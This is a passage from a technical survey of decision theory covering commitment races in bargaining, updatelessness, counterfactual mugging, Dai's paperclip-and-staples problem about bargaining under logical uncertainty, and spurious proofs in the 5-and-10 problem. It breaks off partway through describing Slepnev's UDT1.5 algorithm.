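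The race can depend on the order in which agents work out each other's commitments, rather than on clock time. According to *The Commitment Races problem*, each agent learns about the others at its own pace, and at any point it yields to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent that works out in the morning what its opponent will demand in the afternoon, and then fixes its own demand, has moved second in logical time. An agent can therefore lose by working out what the other side will do. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists this extension of the race into logical time as an open problem in decision theory.

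UDT seems to remove the need to commit quickly, but it has the same difficulty as Demski's recipe for choosing a policy early. An agent that follows UDT can wait for the demand and then do whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, which depends on what its earlier self knew. If that self already knew of the demand for 9, it would have planned to accept 1, and if it knew too little, it might have planned something foolish. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and later wrote that he was glad the commitment could not actually bind him.

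### Before and after learning the other's demand

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that very intelligent agents need not always reach a deal, even though both sides in a failed bargain can see afterwards that some deal would have been better for them. An agent has to choose its strategy before it knows how things turn out. Its strategy can therefore be optimal ex ante, meaning the best given what the agent believes when choosing, without being optimal ex post, meaning the best given what actually happens.

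In the demand game, suppose Alice thinks that with probability q Bob will read her demand and make the best reply, and that otherwise he has already settled on 5. If she demands 5, she gets 5 either way. If she demands 9, she gets 9 with probability q and otherwise nothing. Demanding 9 therefore has the higher expected payoff if q is above 5/9, about 56%. If Alice and Bob both put q at 60%, each expects 5.4 from demanding 9, so both demand 9 and get nothing. Either could have avoided this by waiting to see the other's demand, but would then have been unable to influence it and would have had to settle for 1.

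DiGiovanni concludes that updatelessness does not end commitment races. It can prevent careless commitments, such as ones that overlook someone else's reasonable idea of fairness. But two updateless agents that each avoid using knowledge of the other's demand are in effect playing simultaneous Chicken. Each will be as bold as seems best given its prior beliefs, and the two agents' prior beliefs may differ.

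A popular proposal is to demand a fair share and reject unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. For example, a responder could accept a demand of 9 only 55% of the time. The demander would then average 4.95, slightly less than it would get by asking for 5. In the population described above, committers would do worse than responders however many there were, and would gradually disappear. Against a genuine rock, a responder with this policy averages 0.55 units instead of the 1 it would get by always accepting.

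A single high-stakes meeting may leave no time for committers to disappear. The proposal then works only if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other side chooses its demand in response. DiGiovanni doubts both conditions, because two agents can follow the same decision theory and still model the problem differently or notice different evidence, and an agent that refuses to adjust its policy to its opponent's cannot be confident that the opponent will adjust. DiGiovanni still expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, because more kinds of agents accept them.

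In 2026, DiGiovanni examined more closely how demands can clash even between agents that can commit to programs and have no private information beyond their choice of program. Bob could look up Alice's program before choosing his own. But if Alice expects this, she has a reason to add a clause that demands more if Bob looked first, since looking suggests that he is ready to concede. Bob could instead choose without looking and have his program lower its demand if the two demands clash, but Alice can add a clause against that too. Depending on how he weighs the risk, Bob may then prefer a program that neither looks nor yields, and Alice may reason the same way.

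This is also an argument against predicting such bargains with Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's actual strategy. Players can count on being in equilibrium only if they know a lot about each other's strategies, and here each has a reason to avoid learning about them. But this reason applies only to information that would lead the other side to demand more. DiGiovanni warns that it does not justify ignoring everything the other side proposes for fear of "moving second".

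The other side might propose a way to make failure to agree less harmful. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes an arrangement that leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded. In the demand game, two players who both wrote 9 would then get at least 1 each. This could encourage high demands. If two committers got exactly 1 each, a committer in the population above would average 9 − 8p and a responder 5 − 4p, so committers would do better than responders until everyone committed. Every agent would then get 1, which is less than the 1.8 they averaged without the arrangement. Such an arrangement therefore has to keep the parties from raising their demands in response. The agenda cites conditions under which agents would each want to take part, but some of the assumptions behind them are strong. It also raises the possibility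 that agents could miss their chance by committing to the arrangement too late.

### What the demand game leaves out

In a 2010 LessWrong discussion, one commenter suggested that bargaining would be solved together with decision-making under uncertainty, where an agent cannot prove exactly what each option is worth. Another replied that people had already tried adding uncertainty to bargaining games and it was not enough. On this view, some games have no definite answer because they leave out the facts that decide real bargains.

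The example in the reply was Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model, in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie that loses value with every round of delay. If both players value a unit received one round later at 0.9 of a unit now, the first proposer gets about 5.3 units out of 10. If the second player is less patient and values it at 0.8, the first proposer gets about 7.1. The division therefore depends on the players' patience, which is not part of the one-shot demand game.

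In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), both players choose how tough to be, and more toughness always brings a greater risk that talks break down. The only equilibrium is an equal split, unless one player is more averse to risk, in which case that player gets less. In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2010) studies whether attempts to commit lead to disagreement when they may not succeed. In a later version of the model, a player can back out of a commitment at a cost that is uncertain beforehand. If both players face the same uncertain cost, they always agree. If their costs are independent, they can fail to agree only if low costs are sufficiently likely.

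A comment on Dai's 2023 post describes learning agents that start by aiming for their best possible payoff and lower their aim step by step until they reach one they can get. The agent that lowers its aim more slowly tends to get more, but if the two agents' rates are very different, they may miss a deal that both would prefer. The commenter presented this as unfinished work.

The 2010 reply is convincing for most everyday bargains, where both sides can revise their offers and lose something by delaying. It does not cover a player who is truly committed to never accepting less than 9, against whom even a very patient opponent does best by taking 1. A better theory of uncertainty would not be enough either. It could help Alice decide how to act on her 60% estimate, but the estimate would stay at 60% because she has a reason not to look.

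### Does the uncertainty itself give an agent power?

In the demand game, the advantage comes entirely from being committed while the other side can still respond. Thomas Schelling analysed this advantage in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, two people parachute into unfamiliar country and have to meet. Both have maps and radios, but one radio can only send. Its owner announces a position and stays there, so the other person, who now knows where to go, has to do all the walking. The broken receiver helps because its owner cannot hear a request to move. If the radio could not send either, the owner would gain nothing by sitting still.

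The human's ignorance in the demand game works like the broken receiver, because the agent knows that the human cannot respond to it. A human who could predict perfectly but had irrevocably written 9 would do just as well. The ignorance helps only if the agent learns of the demand before fixing its own number. If the agent has already fixed its number at 5, a human who demands 9 gets nothing. A strong agent could therefore protect itself by refusing to predict, provided the human knows that it refuses, since the human would then have no reason to expect a 1 in reply to a 9. If the human does not know, the human still demands 9 and both get nothing.

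In another kind of bargain, an agent can gain from being hard to predict without making any commitment. *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) treats computing as part of a bargainer's strategy. In its example, two delivery companies could save money by pooling their vehicles. Planning the routes is a very hard computation, and each company has a limited number of steps to use on its own routes, the other company's routes or a joint plan. When time runs out, one of them makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the other refuses, each company uses the plan it has found for itself.

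A company that knows it will receive the offer should spend every step on its own routes, because this raises the least it would accept. If the proposer knows in advance how good each plan will be, it should put all its effort into either the joint plan or its own routes. If it does not know, it may spend some steps on the other company's routes to estimate what that company will accept. When neither company knows which of them will make the offer, some cases have no equilibrium in fixed strategies, and each company has to randomise over what to compute.

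A receiver can gain from the proposer's uncertainty about the value of the receiver's own plan. Suppose the joint plan is worth 10, the proposer's own plan is worth 1, and the receiver's own plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or 4. The receiver always accepts an offer of 4, which leaves the proposer with 6. It accepts an offer of 2 only if its own plan is worth 2, so that offer leaves the proposer with either 8 or 1, an average of 4.5. The proposer therefore offers 4, and a receiver whose plan is worth only 2 gets 2 more than it would if the proposer had computed the plan's value.

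If the proposer has the receiver's delivery data and its routing program, and the program uses no randomness, then the proposer's uncertainty is logical. This uncertainty gives the receiver a better deal, although the receiver has made no threat and would have accepted 2. But if the chance that the receiver's plan is worth 4 is below 2/7 (about 29%), the proposer does better to offer 2 and risk a refusal. The receiver then gets no more than its own plan is worth, and if that is 4, it refuses and the companies lose the gain from pooling.

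## Does a bargain still bind once the mathematical fact it depended on is known?

Two agents can make a deal about a mathematical fact that neither has worked out. Each accepts a loss if the fact turns out one way in return for a gain if it turns out the other. Once they do the calculation, the agent that loses will want to back out. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Wei Dai asks whether that agent should keep its side of the deal, even if the two never made the deal but would have.

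### Paperclips and staples

In Dai's problem, one agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. Omega, an imaginary being that is always honest and predicts other agents reliably, calculates the millionth digit of pi. Whether the digit is odd or even determines which agent controls the universe and what the universe can produce.

| Millionth digit | Agent in control | Possible paperclips | Possible staples |
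|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip maximiser | 10^10 | 10^20 |
| Even | Staples maximiser | 10^20 | 10^10 |

The agent in control can make the paperclips or the staples, but not both. Either way, it gets a universe that suits the other agent's goal far better than its own.

The digit is odd, so the paperclip maximiser is in control, and its own calculation confirms Omega's. The staples maximiser then asks it to hand over the universe. The argument is that, before the paperclip maximiser knew the digit, it would have wanted a deal in which whichever agent got control gave it to the other.

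Without the deal, the paperclip maximiser has a 1/2 chance of 10^10 paperclips, or 5 × 10^9 on average. With the deal, it has a 1/2 chance of 10^20, or 5 × 10^19 on average, which is ten billion times as many. The staples maximiser gains just as much. The deal favours the paperclip maximiser as long as it thinks the digit has more than about a one in ten billion chance of being even.

Once the paperclip maximiser knows that the digit is odd, it loses 10^10 paperclips by handing over control and gains none. The staples maximiser has nothing to offer in return, because it could have given up 10^20 paperclips only if the digit had been even.

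If the staples maximiser is right, agents should apparently honour any deal they would have made without knowing the facts they now know. Dai asks whether this extends to deals they would have made if they had not known the first digit of pi, or that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staples maximiser is wrong, it is unclear whether the two agents should also refuse the exchange beforehand, when both expect to gain so much from it.

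The request makes sense only if the staples maximiser would have handed over control in the other case. Commenters treated this as an assumption of the problem, since making such a deal with an unknown program would be pointless.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov had already described a similar conflict with only one agent and a predictor, in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided Omega predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent learns the rules after the coin has landed tails, and it will never meet Omega again.

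Paying now brings the agent nothing, but before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. An agent using UDT therefore pays, while an agent that updates on the coin and then picks the better act keeps its $100.

One commenter defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads instead, and that Omega then explained it would have handed over $10,000 if it had not predicted a refusal. Anyone who heard this would wish they were the sort of person who pays. The case for paying is even stronger in a symmetrical variant, where Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other outcome. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 either way, while one that always refuses gets nothing.

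Later in 2009, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Omega asks for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would have given up the $100 in the even case. Nesov wanted to challenge the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not have been otherwise.

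Vladimir Slepnev argued in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) that Dai's problem seems equivalent to this game with a few additions. Handing over the universe corresponds to paying the $100, and the 10^20 paperclips correspond to the $10,000. The staples maximiser's willingness to reciprocate replaces Omega's prediction. The main addition is that someone who cannot yet compute the digit has to settle how the agent will decide, although the agent itself will be able to compute it later.

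### Writing a successor

Slepnev used this last feature to argue that the agent should pay. In his version, Omega asks for $100 if the millionth digit of pi is odd and may pay $10,000 if it is even.

1. A good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to doing beforehand.
2. Committing oneself beforehand is like being an AI that has to write its own successor.
3. Suppose an AI has to write a program P that will play this game, and the AI receives whatever P wins or loses. The AI cannot compute the digit, but P will have all the computing power it needs.
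4. The AI has only one thing to decide, which is whether P pays when Omega asks.
5. Making P pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. At even odds, this bet is worth $4,950.
6. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi should therefore write a P that pays. By step 1, it should also pay when it plays the game itself, even if it can already compute the digit.

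The bet is worth taking whenever the chance of an even digit is above about 1%, so the argument does not depend on the odds being exactly equal. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), written after a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Slepnev says that a "stupid" agent that cannot compute the digit should agree to pay, while a "smart" agent that finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 should apparently refuse. Yet if the stupid agent had to write a smart one, it would write one that pays.

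Calculating digits of pi can still be useful to P. Suppose someone offers P an ordinary bet on the terms in step 5 and lets it calculate first. P should accept only if the digit is even. To the AI beforehand, this is worth $5,000, which is $50 more than accepting without calculating. In the game with Omega, a P that calculates the digit and refuses when it is odd wins nothing whether the digit is odd or even, because the prize depends on what P would have done if the digit had been odd. The goal in the workshop notes is therefore a decision theory under which P pays Omega but does the calculation before an ordinary bet.

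Step 1 is open to doubt. A commenter asked whether anyone had proved that agents do best by following the commitments they would have made. Another replied that no such proof could cover every possible world, since agents might be punished in some worlds for doing exactly that. Slepnev also thought the argument might show only that it is strange to represent logical uncertainty with probabilities.

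The argument is most convincing as advice to someone who is about to build an agent. That person does not know the digit and will receive the winnings, so they have an ordinary reason to make P pay. It is less clear why an existing agent that knows the digit should care what its builder would have preferred. Slepnev drew this distinction himself. He thought that the answer to what kind of AI to write very likely involved a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical claims, but he found Dai's question of what decision theory to follow oneself much harder.

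### Does the impossible case have any value?

Nesov's first objection to the staples maximiser was that a digit of pi differs from a coin toss. A coin toss has two possible outcomes. A UDT agent values both, and when it sees the coin it learns only which one it is in. But a mathematical fact determines which outcomes are possible. No possible world has an even millionth digit of pi, so paperclips in such a world are worth nothing. Both agents can compute the digit, so they can take it into account in any strategy they work out together. The paperclip maximiser should therefore keep the universe.

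Dai replied by asking what the paperclip maximiser should have done if Omega had explained the set-up before it could compute the digit, and had offered to replace it with an AI that would later hand over control. Accepting would have given it an even chance of 10^20 paperclips instead of an even chance of 10^10. If it should have accepted, then the agent that keeps the universe would have rewritten itself earlier, given the chance. If it should have refused, Dai asked which decision theory would justify that.

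This persuaded Nesov that he was confused about the problem. He described it as a lottery in which the winner gets control. While neither agent knows who has won, both have a reason to agree that the winner will give way. Once the winner knows, it chooses between 10^10 and nothing, and the loser cannot bargain. Learning the digit therefore seems to make the game worth less, whatever the digit is.

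Nesov then suggested that there was nothing odd about this, though he withdrew the view in an edit to the same comment. He had reasoned that only the winner can give the loser the large prize, and that resolving the uncertainty strengthens the winner and weakens the loser, which naturally puts the prize out of the loser's reach.

The explanation he withdrew describes the agents' bargaining power correctly, but it does not answer Dai. Before the calculation, neither agent knows whether it will be the winner, and each would give up the winner's extra strength for a chance at the much larger prize. Knowing the result does not make the actual winner worse off, since it gets 10^10 paperclips by refusing and none by giving way. The knowledge lowers only an average that includes the case now known to be impossible, so the disagreement is about whether that average should still matter.

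Nesov also challenged step 4 of Slepnev's argument. He said that P can compute the digit and act accordingly, so it does not have to follow a fixed instruction to pay or refuse. Another commenter pointed out that Omega asks for money only if the digit is odd, so P already knows the digit is odd when Omega asks, and the AI still has only one choice to make. Nesov agreed, but said that P should refuse, because it can infer from being asked that the case in which it would have won does not exist. Slepnev first thought this refuted his argument, then decided it did not.

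Slepnev acknowledged that his own view has a serious drawback. The agent would keep its original probabilities for mathematical claims forever, so it would go on accepting bargains that help its copies in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, even after working out that 2 + 2 = 4. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) illustrates this drawback more vividly. Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. UDT recommends paying every time, since the calculation is the same each week. After 100 weeks the agent has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world in which it would have received $1,000,000. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by then, and sooner if Omega has used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

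Demski also considers treating the possible outcomes as parties to a bargain, which might agree to such payments only some of the time. This is hard to apply to a single counterfactual mugging because the outcome that benefits has nothing to offer the one that pays, just as the staples maximiser has nothing to offer the paperclip maximiser.

One way to limit the loss is to honour only deals based on ignorance that somebody actually had. Slepnev suggested using what an AI's programmer knew when they chose how it would make decisions. If the programmer knew the first digit of pi but not the millionth, the AI should honour deals about the millionth digit but not the first. This rules out deals based on not knowing that 1 + 1 = 2, but it makes the AI's behaviour depend on what its programmer happened to know. If the paperclip maximiser's programmer had looked up the millionth digit beforehand,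 the AI would have no obligation to the staples maximiser.

### What would the agent have done if the digit were different?

Even an agent that wants to honour such deals may be unable to say what they require. Suppose Omega pays an agent $10,000 if the 10,001st decimal digit of pi is odd, provided the agent would have given up $100 if the digit had been even. The digit is 5, so Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if it had been even. If Omega just runs the agent's program, the program may calculate the digit itself and find that it is odd.

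An agent could exploit this by paying only when the digit is odd. Omega would run the program, see it pay, and hand over $10,000. When a digit really was even and Omega asked for money, the agent would refuse, so it could win the prize without ever paying.

Nesov's Omega avoids this by performing "surgery" on the program. It finds the step that tests whether the digit is odd, replaces the result with "no", and runs the altered program. That program does not pay, so the agent gets nothing.

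Dai asked what Omega would do if the question were about the number 1 instead of a digit of pi. He argued that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if 1 were even, or if the 10,001st digit of pi were even. The answer depends on how Omega's program handles the question, and an agent that knew Omega's program could rewrite itself to get the answer it wanted. But there is a definite answer to what an agent would do if it were told that the digit was even, and Omega can find it by running the agent on that input.

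Nesov thought the difference was one of degree. Few of an agent's other beliefs depend on a distant digit of pi, so Omega can change that digit without changing much else. Changing whether 1 is even would affect almost everything the agent knows.

Dai noticed that the surgery also gives the agent an ordinary reason to pay. An agent that calculates the digit and gets the result that calls for payment cannot tell whether it has the true digit or is an altered copy inside Omega's prediction. If it is a copy, paying wins the original agent $10,000. The agent should therefore act as if it does not know the digit. This reasoning does not require the agent to value impossible worlds, but it applies only if Omega predicts by altering copies.

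A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* raised the objection again, arguing that the game is not well defined if the agent checks the digit for itself. If the digit is odd, a correct check could not have shown that it was even, so there is no answer to what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even.

If the digit is odd, one can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", because a false assumption implies anything. Slepnev proposed that Omega accept whichever statement has a much shorter proof. A short proof is likely to use the agent's program directly, while a long one may work by calculating the digit and then deriving the statement from the contradiction.

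Dai asked what would happen if there were also a very short proof of the digit's parity. The agent might then be unable to arrange an even shorter proof that it would pay, and would lose the prize through no fault of its own. Slepnev replied that a mathematical fact may work as a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. This condition would also limit which bargains bind, excluding, for example, a deal about whether 1 + 1 = 2.

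Dai did not think the objection affected his own problem. Nobody has to specify how Omega predicts anything in that problem, because working out what the staples maximiser would have expected of the other agent is part of the solution. Slepnev answered that one still has to know that expectation to judge whether the offer is fair. If so, the difficulty remains, but the agent now has to resolve it.

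This difficulty arises only for deals that the agents never made. If the two agents sign the deal before calculating the digit, the contract requires whichever agent gets control to hand it over, so nobody needs to know what anyone would have done in an impossible world.

### One digit or many?

Slepnev offered another reason to pay. About half of all such digits are even, so an agent that might meet many Omegas using different digits does better by always paying. He admitted that this was "cheating", because the problem mentions only one digit.

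Nesov replied that it answers a different question. An agent that knows the digit does best in each separate game by keeping the universe, but an agent that has to choose one rule for many games should cooperate. If the games can't be separated, the problem statement should specify that. Slepnev agreed.

A similar argument, from a commenter on Slepnev's post, relies on other agents that actually exist. If the universe is large enough to contain many such pairs, staples maximisers will be in control in about half of them. A paperclip maximiser that gives way can expect staples maximisers elsewhere to do the same, which produces many more paperclips overall. This argument doesn't depend on Omega mentioning pi.

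If the digit is treated as one of many, it also matters how Omega chose it. If Omega picked its position at random, the digit can be treated like a coin toss. But Omega could have searched for a digit for which the agent is asked to pay. One commenter on the 2009 post worried that an Omega that already knew the digits could use them to extract money reliably. Nesov answered that Omega is not trying to win and only carries out the thought experiment. A real bargaining partner might well be trying to win. If fewer than about 1% of the digits it chose favoured the agent, a policy of paying would lose money on average.

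The agent also has to consider which other predictors it might have met. In the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*, a commenter imagined a being called No-mega, which pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. With these payoffs, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below about 33%. In the original problem, the agent has met Omega and has no evidence that No-mega exists, so most participants ignored No-mega. But a policy chosen before any observation depends on how likely the agent was to meet each being, as judged at that point.

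### Two people building an AI

Dai's practical example is a negotiation between two people who are building an AI together but want different things from it. They don't yet know how capable it will be or how efficiently it will achieve each person's goals. Dai treats these as logical facts, assuming they follow from what the two already know, although some may also depend on events outside the AI.

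They could agree now on how much weight the AI will give each person's goals, but once they know more, these weights will probably look wrong. Or they could give the AI both sets of goals separately and have it choose the weights later, using a formal bargaining rule. Dai also asks whether they should follow the staples maximiser's reasoning and bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

Suppose Alice and Bob's AI will have 10 units of resources, and two cases seem equally likely. In one, each unit can produce either 10 units of value for Alice or 1 for Bob. In the other, each unit can produce either 1 for Alice or 10 for Bob.

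| | Alice's goals are cheaper | Bob's goals are cheaper | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal weights, fixed now** | Alice 100, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 100 | 50 |
| **Nash solution, applied later** | Alice 50, Bob 5 | Alice 5, Bob 50 | 27.5 |

With equal weights, the AI uses all the resources on whichever person's goals take fewer resources to achieve. The Nash solution here divides the resources equally. Both people expect almost twice as much from fixing the weights now than from waiting, but one of them will end up with nothing and will wish they had waited.

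Even with the weights fixed, the AI still has to learn whose goals are easier to achieve before it can decide what to do. The weights determine only how it trades one person's gains against the other's. Agreeing on them early is worth 22.5 units to each person here.

If the first case has a probability above about 91%, Bob expects more from the later bargain than from equal weights. If Alice and Bob already know that the first case holds, Bob gets 5 by bargaining and nothing from equal weights. If he followed the staples maximiser's example, he would have to accept getting nothing because of a deal he would have made when he knew less.

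Dai also applied the problem to conflicting desires within one person. It may be better to wait until more of the relevant facts are known before merging them into a single set of goals. Nesov regarded waiting as the safe default, since merging throws away information that may turn out to matter. The example with Alice and Bob shows that waiting can also have disadvantages.

### Agreements that depend on shared uncertainty

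Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a similar case for early agreements about the results of an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI. Some deals, like fire insurance, benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. The paper is mostly about empirical uncertainty, but one of its examples involves logical uncertainty.

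| Agreement | What the parties do not know | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China share future resources | Which of them would otherwise come to dominate | Empirical |
| Bill takes on more risk to insure Beth's future wealth | Whether private owners will receive resources in space by 2060 | Empirical |
| Ava and Ben insure each other's research | Whether an unproved mathematical conjecture is true | Logical |
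| Adam and Annie trade resources | Whether there are objective moral facts | Depends on the nature of morality |

In the two-country example, each country has an even chance of controlling 10,000 units of resources and otherwise ends up with 1. Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable to them. Each country would then value the gamble only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000.

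The joint gain from a deal shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win. Forethought measures this gain as the resources left over after giving each side just enough to make it indifferent to the gamble. The gain is 98% of the total at even odds, 60% if one side has a 90% chance of winning, and about 9% if it has a 99% chance. If one side is certain to win, nothing is left over, and the loser is in the same position as the staples maximiser.

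Forethought shows that waiting reduces the expected gain even if the odds are already uneven. Neither side can expect its estimate of the odds to move in a particular direction, because if it did, it would already have changed the estimate. Because the gain falls faster the further the odds move from even, the average gain after new evidence is lower than the gain before it. The weaker side has more reason to settle early, and it can offer the stronger side a larger share in return for settling early too.

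This proof relies on standard probability theory, which assumes logical omniscience, so it does not carry over directly to unproved mathematical claims, but the basic point still applies to Ava and Ben. Ava's research depends on the conjecture being true and Ben's on it being false, so they agree that whoever turns out to be right will pay the other. Once someone proves or refutes the conjecture, the winner no longer has a reason to offer such a deal.

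If Ava and Ben bet on a conjecture, Ben could already have found a proof, or have a computer that can find one, without Ava knowing. An offer from him to bet may therefore be evidence that he has worked out the answer. A bet on a future toss of a fair coin doesn't carry this risk, because both can agree that the odds are even.

The moral example is harder to classify. Forethought suggests that the parties could let an AI model settle the question, agreeing beforehand on the model and the wording. If they choose an existing model whose output involves no randomness, and fix everything it will read, they are betting on the output of a known program, so their uncertainty is logical whatever the nature of morality. If the model does not exist yet, they are also betting on how someone will build it.

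A signed agreement also needs enforcement. A country that becomes sure it can take everything has a strong reason to break its promise, and no higher authority can stop it. Forethought considers several remedies, including growing at the same pace so that neither side gains a decisive lead, having jointly designed AI systems enforce the agreement, and renegotiating in stages. Renegotiation would lose much of the benefit, because the new terms would reflect whatever advantage one side had gained since the first agreement.

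Forethought worries mainly that people will make early deals before they are wise enough. It distinguishes someone who regrets a fair bet because they lost from someone who later sees that they reasoned poorly when they made it. One proposed safeguard would cancel a deal if a party had seriously misjudged it, given what was knowable at the time. This standard is hard to apply to a digit of pi, which anyone with enough computing time could have known. So a contract about a mathematical fact would have to specify how much calculation each party should have done before signing.

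## Which decision theories can handle logical facts they do not yet know?

An agent's own choice can be a logical fact too. If the agent is a program, its code and input determine what it will do, so an agent that knew both, and everything that follows from them, would know its decision before making it. To choose well, it would still have to consider what would happen if it acted differently, which the standard decision theories have trouble with.

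The probability of B given A is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of A. Suppose an agent is certain that it will take the left path. The probability that it goes right is then zero, and so is the probability that it goes right and finds money. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, the probability that it finds money given that it goes right is therefore 0/0, which is undefined. EDT compares acts by these conditional probabilities, so it cannot evaluate an act that the agent is certain not to take.

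CDT avoids the division by setting the act directly in a causal model. FDT instead changes the output of the decision procedure. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein found it unclear how this change should affect programs that resemble the agent's program but don't contain it.

Adding a little uncertainty makes the conditional probabilities defined, but they can still be misleading. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* imagines an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose the agent is almost sure to take a $5 note rather than a $10 note, and repairing the damage to its circuits would cost $50. Taking the $10 would be strong evidence of damage, so the agent values that choice at about −$40 and takes the $5. The agent is right that damage would probably have caused it to take the $10, but taking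 the $10 would not cause the damage.

### A valid proof of a bad decision

Agents that use proofs instead of probabilities have a similar difficulty, known as the 5-and-10 problem. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 may wrongly conclude that taking the $10 would get it nothing. Demski and Garrabrant show that this can happen even to an agent that starts with no opinion about what it will do.

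The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. If it runs out of time, it takes the $10. With enough time to search, it always takes the $5, even though it gets whichever amount it takes and so would do better with the $10.

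The reason is Löb's theorem, which states that if a set of axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its supposition is false.
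4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much from its own axioms by reading its code.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Researchers call such a proof spurious. It is valid, but it gives the $10 a low value only because the agent will not take it. Thinking for longer does not help, since an agent with too little time to find the proof would have taken the $10.

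The agent could instead check the shortest proofs first and take whichever note they show is worth more. This works here because there is a very short proof that the $10 is worth more. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how this method can fail. If the world runs a long calculation before paying out the $10, the natural proof must include that calculation, which makes it longer. The spurious proof does not need to include it, because it relies only on the fact that the agent does not take the $10. The agent may then find the spurious proof first.

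In Slepnev's main example, the agent receives a proof from another program, checks that it is valid and acts on it. The other program can supply a valid proof that leads the agent to accept 5 when it could have had 10. *Towards a New Decision Theory* relies on an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine", which could also lead an agent to accept the smaller amount, even if it never made a logical mistake.

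An agent can avoid the problem by not comparing its options. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* describes an agent that acts once it has proved that some action achieves a fixed goal, such as getting at least $7. It needs a proof only about the action it takes, so it doesn't have to suppose anything false. But the problem returns if the agent has a fallback option and looks for a proof that something else is better. It may prove that if it takes the fallback, it will get almost nothing, and then make this conditional true by not taking the fallback.

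Unlimited computing power also helps. Soares and Fallenstein analyse an agent that can tell whether any statement has a proof. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to one of them. Suppose its axioms proved that it would not take some action. They would then also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would therefore take either that action, which contradicts the proof, or another one that provably leads to the best outcome. So if the axioms are consistent, the agent gets the best outcome it can prove attainable.

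However, no real agent can check every possible proof, and the method is unreliable when applied to someone else's program. Suppose the method has to find the best action for a program that always picks the action with the lowest of three payoffs. It can prove that the program never picks the action with the middle payoff. It can therefore also prove that if the program picks that action, it gets the highest payoff, and so the method may recommend that action.

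### Giving weight to theories that may be false

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes how Slepnev, Paul Christiano and others tried in 2013 to replace the intuition subroutine with a definite procedure. They were looking for a logical prior, meaning the probabilities an agent assigns to mathematical claims before working them out and still uses to choose policies afterwards. Such a prior must give some weight to false claims, and so to theories that contradict themselves.

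They first tried building theories at random, adding one axiom at a time and checking only that the result had no short proof of a contradiction. This can get stuck, because adding an axiom and adding its negation may both lead to short contradictions. They then tried scoring each theory from 0 to 1 by its chance of passing a randomly chosen consistency check. A would imply B if the best-scoring theory containing A also contained B. But the usual axioms of arithmetic can neither prove nor refute their own consistency, so adding either the statement that they are consistent or its negation gives a theory with a score of 1, and arithmetic would imply both.

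Slepnev and Christiano settled on giving more weight to shorter proofs. A natural proof of what an untaken action would lead to goes directly from the action to the result. A spurious proof is usually longer because it first has to simulate the agent to show that the agent does not take the action.

Suppose an agent that will take the $10 estimates what it would get by taking the $5 instead, and it weights proofs about this so that each extra step halves a proof's weight. If a spurious proof that taking the $5 yields $100 is five steps longer than the natural proof that it yields $5, the spurious proof gets 1/33 of their combined weight. The agent then values taking the $5 at about $7.88, which is too high but still less than $10.

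The resulting algorithm, which Slepnev called UDT1.5, makes a decision in four steps.

1. Choose a set of theories and give each one a weight. For an unknown digit of pi, these could be ordinary arithmetic plus "the digit is even" and ordinary arithmetic plus "the digit is odd", with a weight of 1/2 each. One of them contradicts itself, but the agent has not worked out which.
2. Pick a theory at random according to these weights, generate a random proof in it and discard the proof if it is invalid. Repeat this many times.
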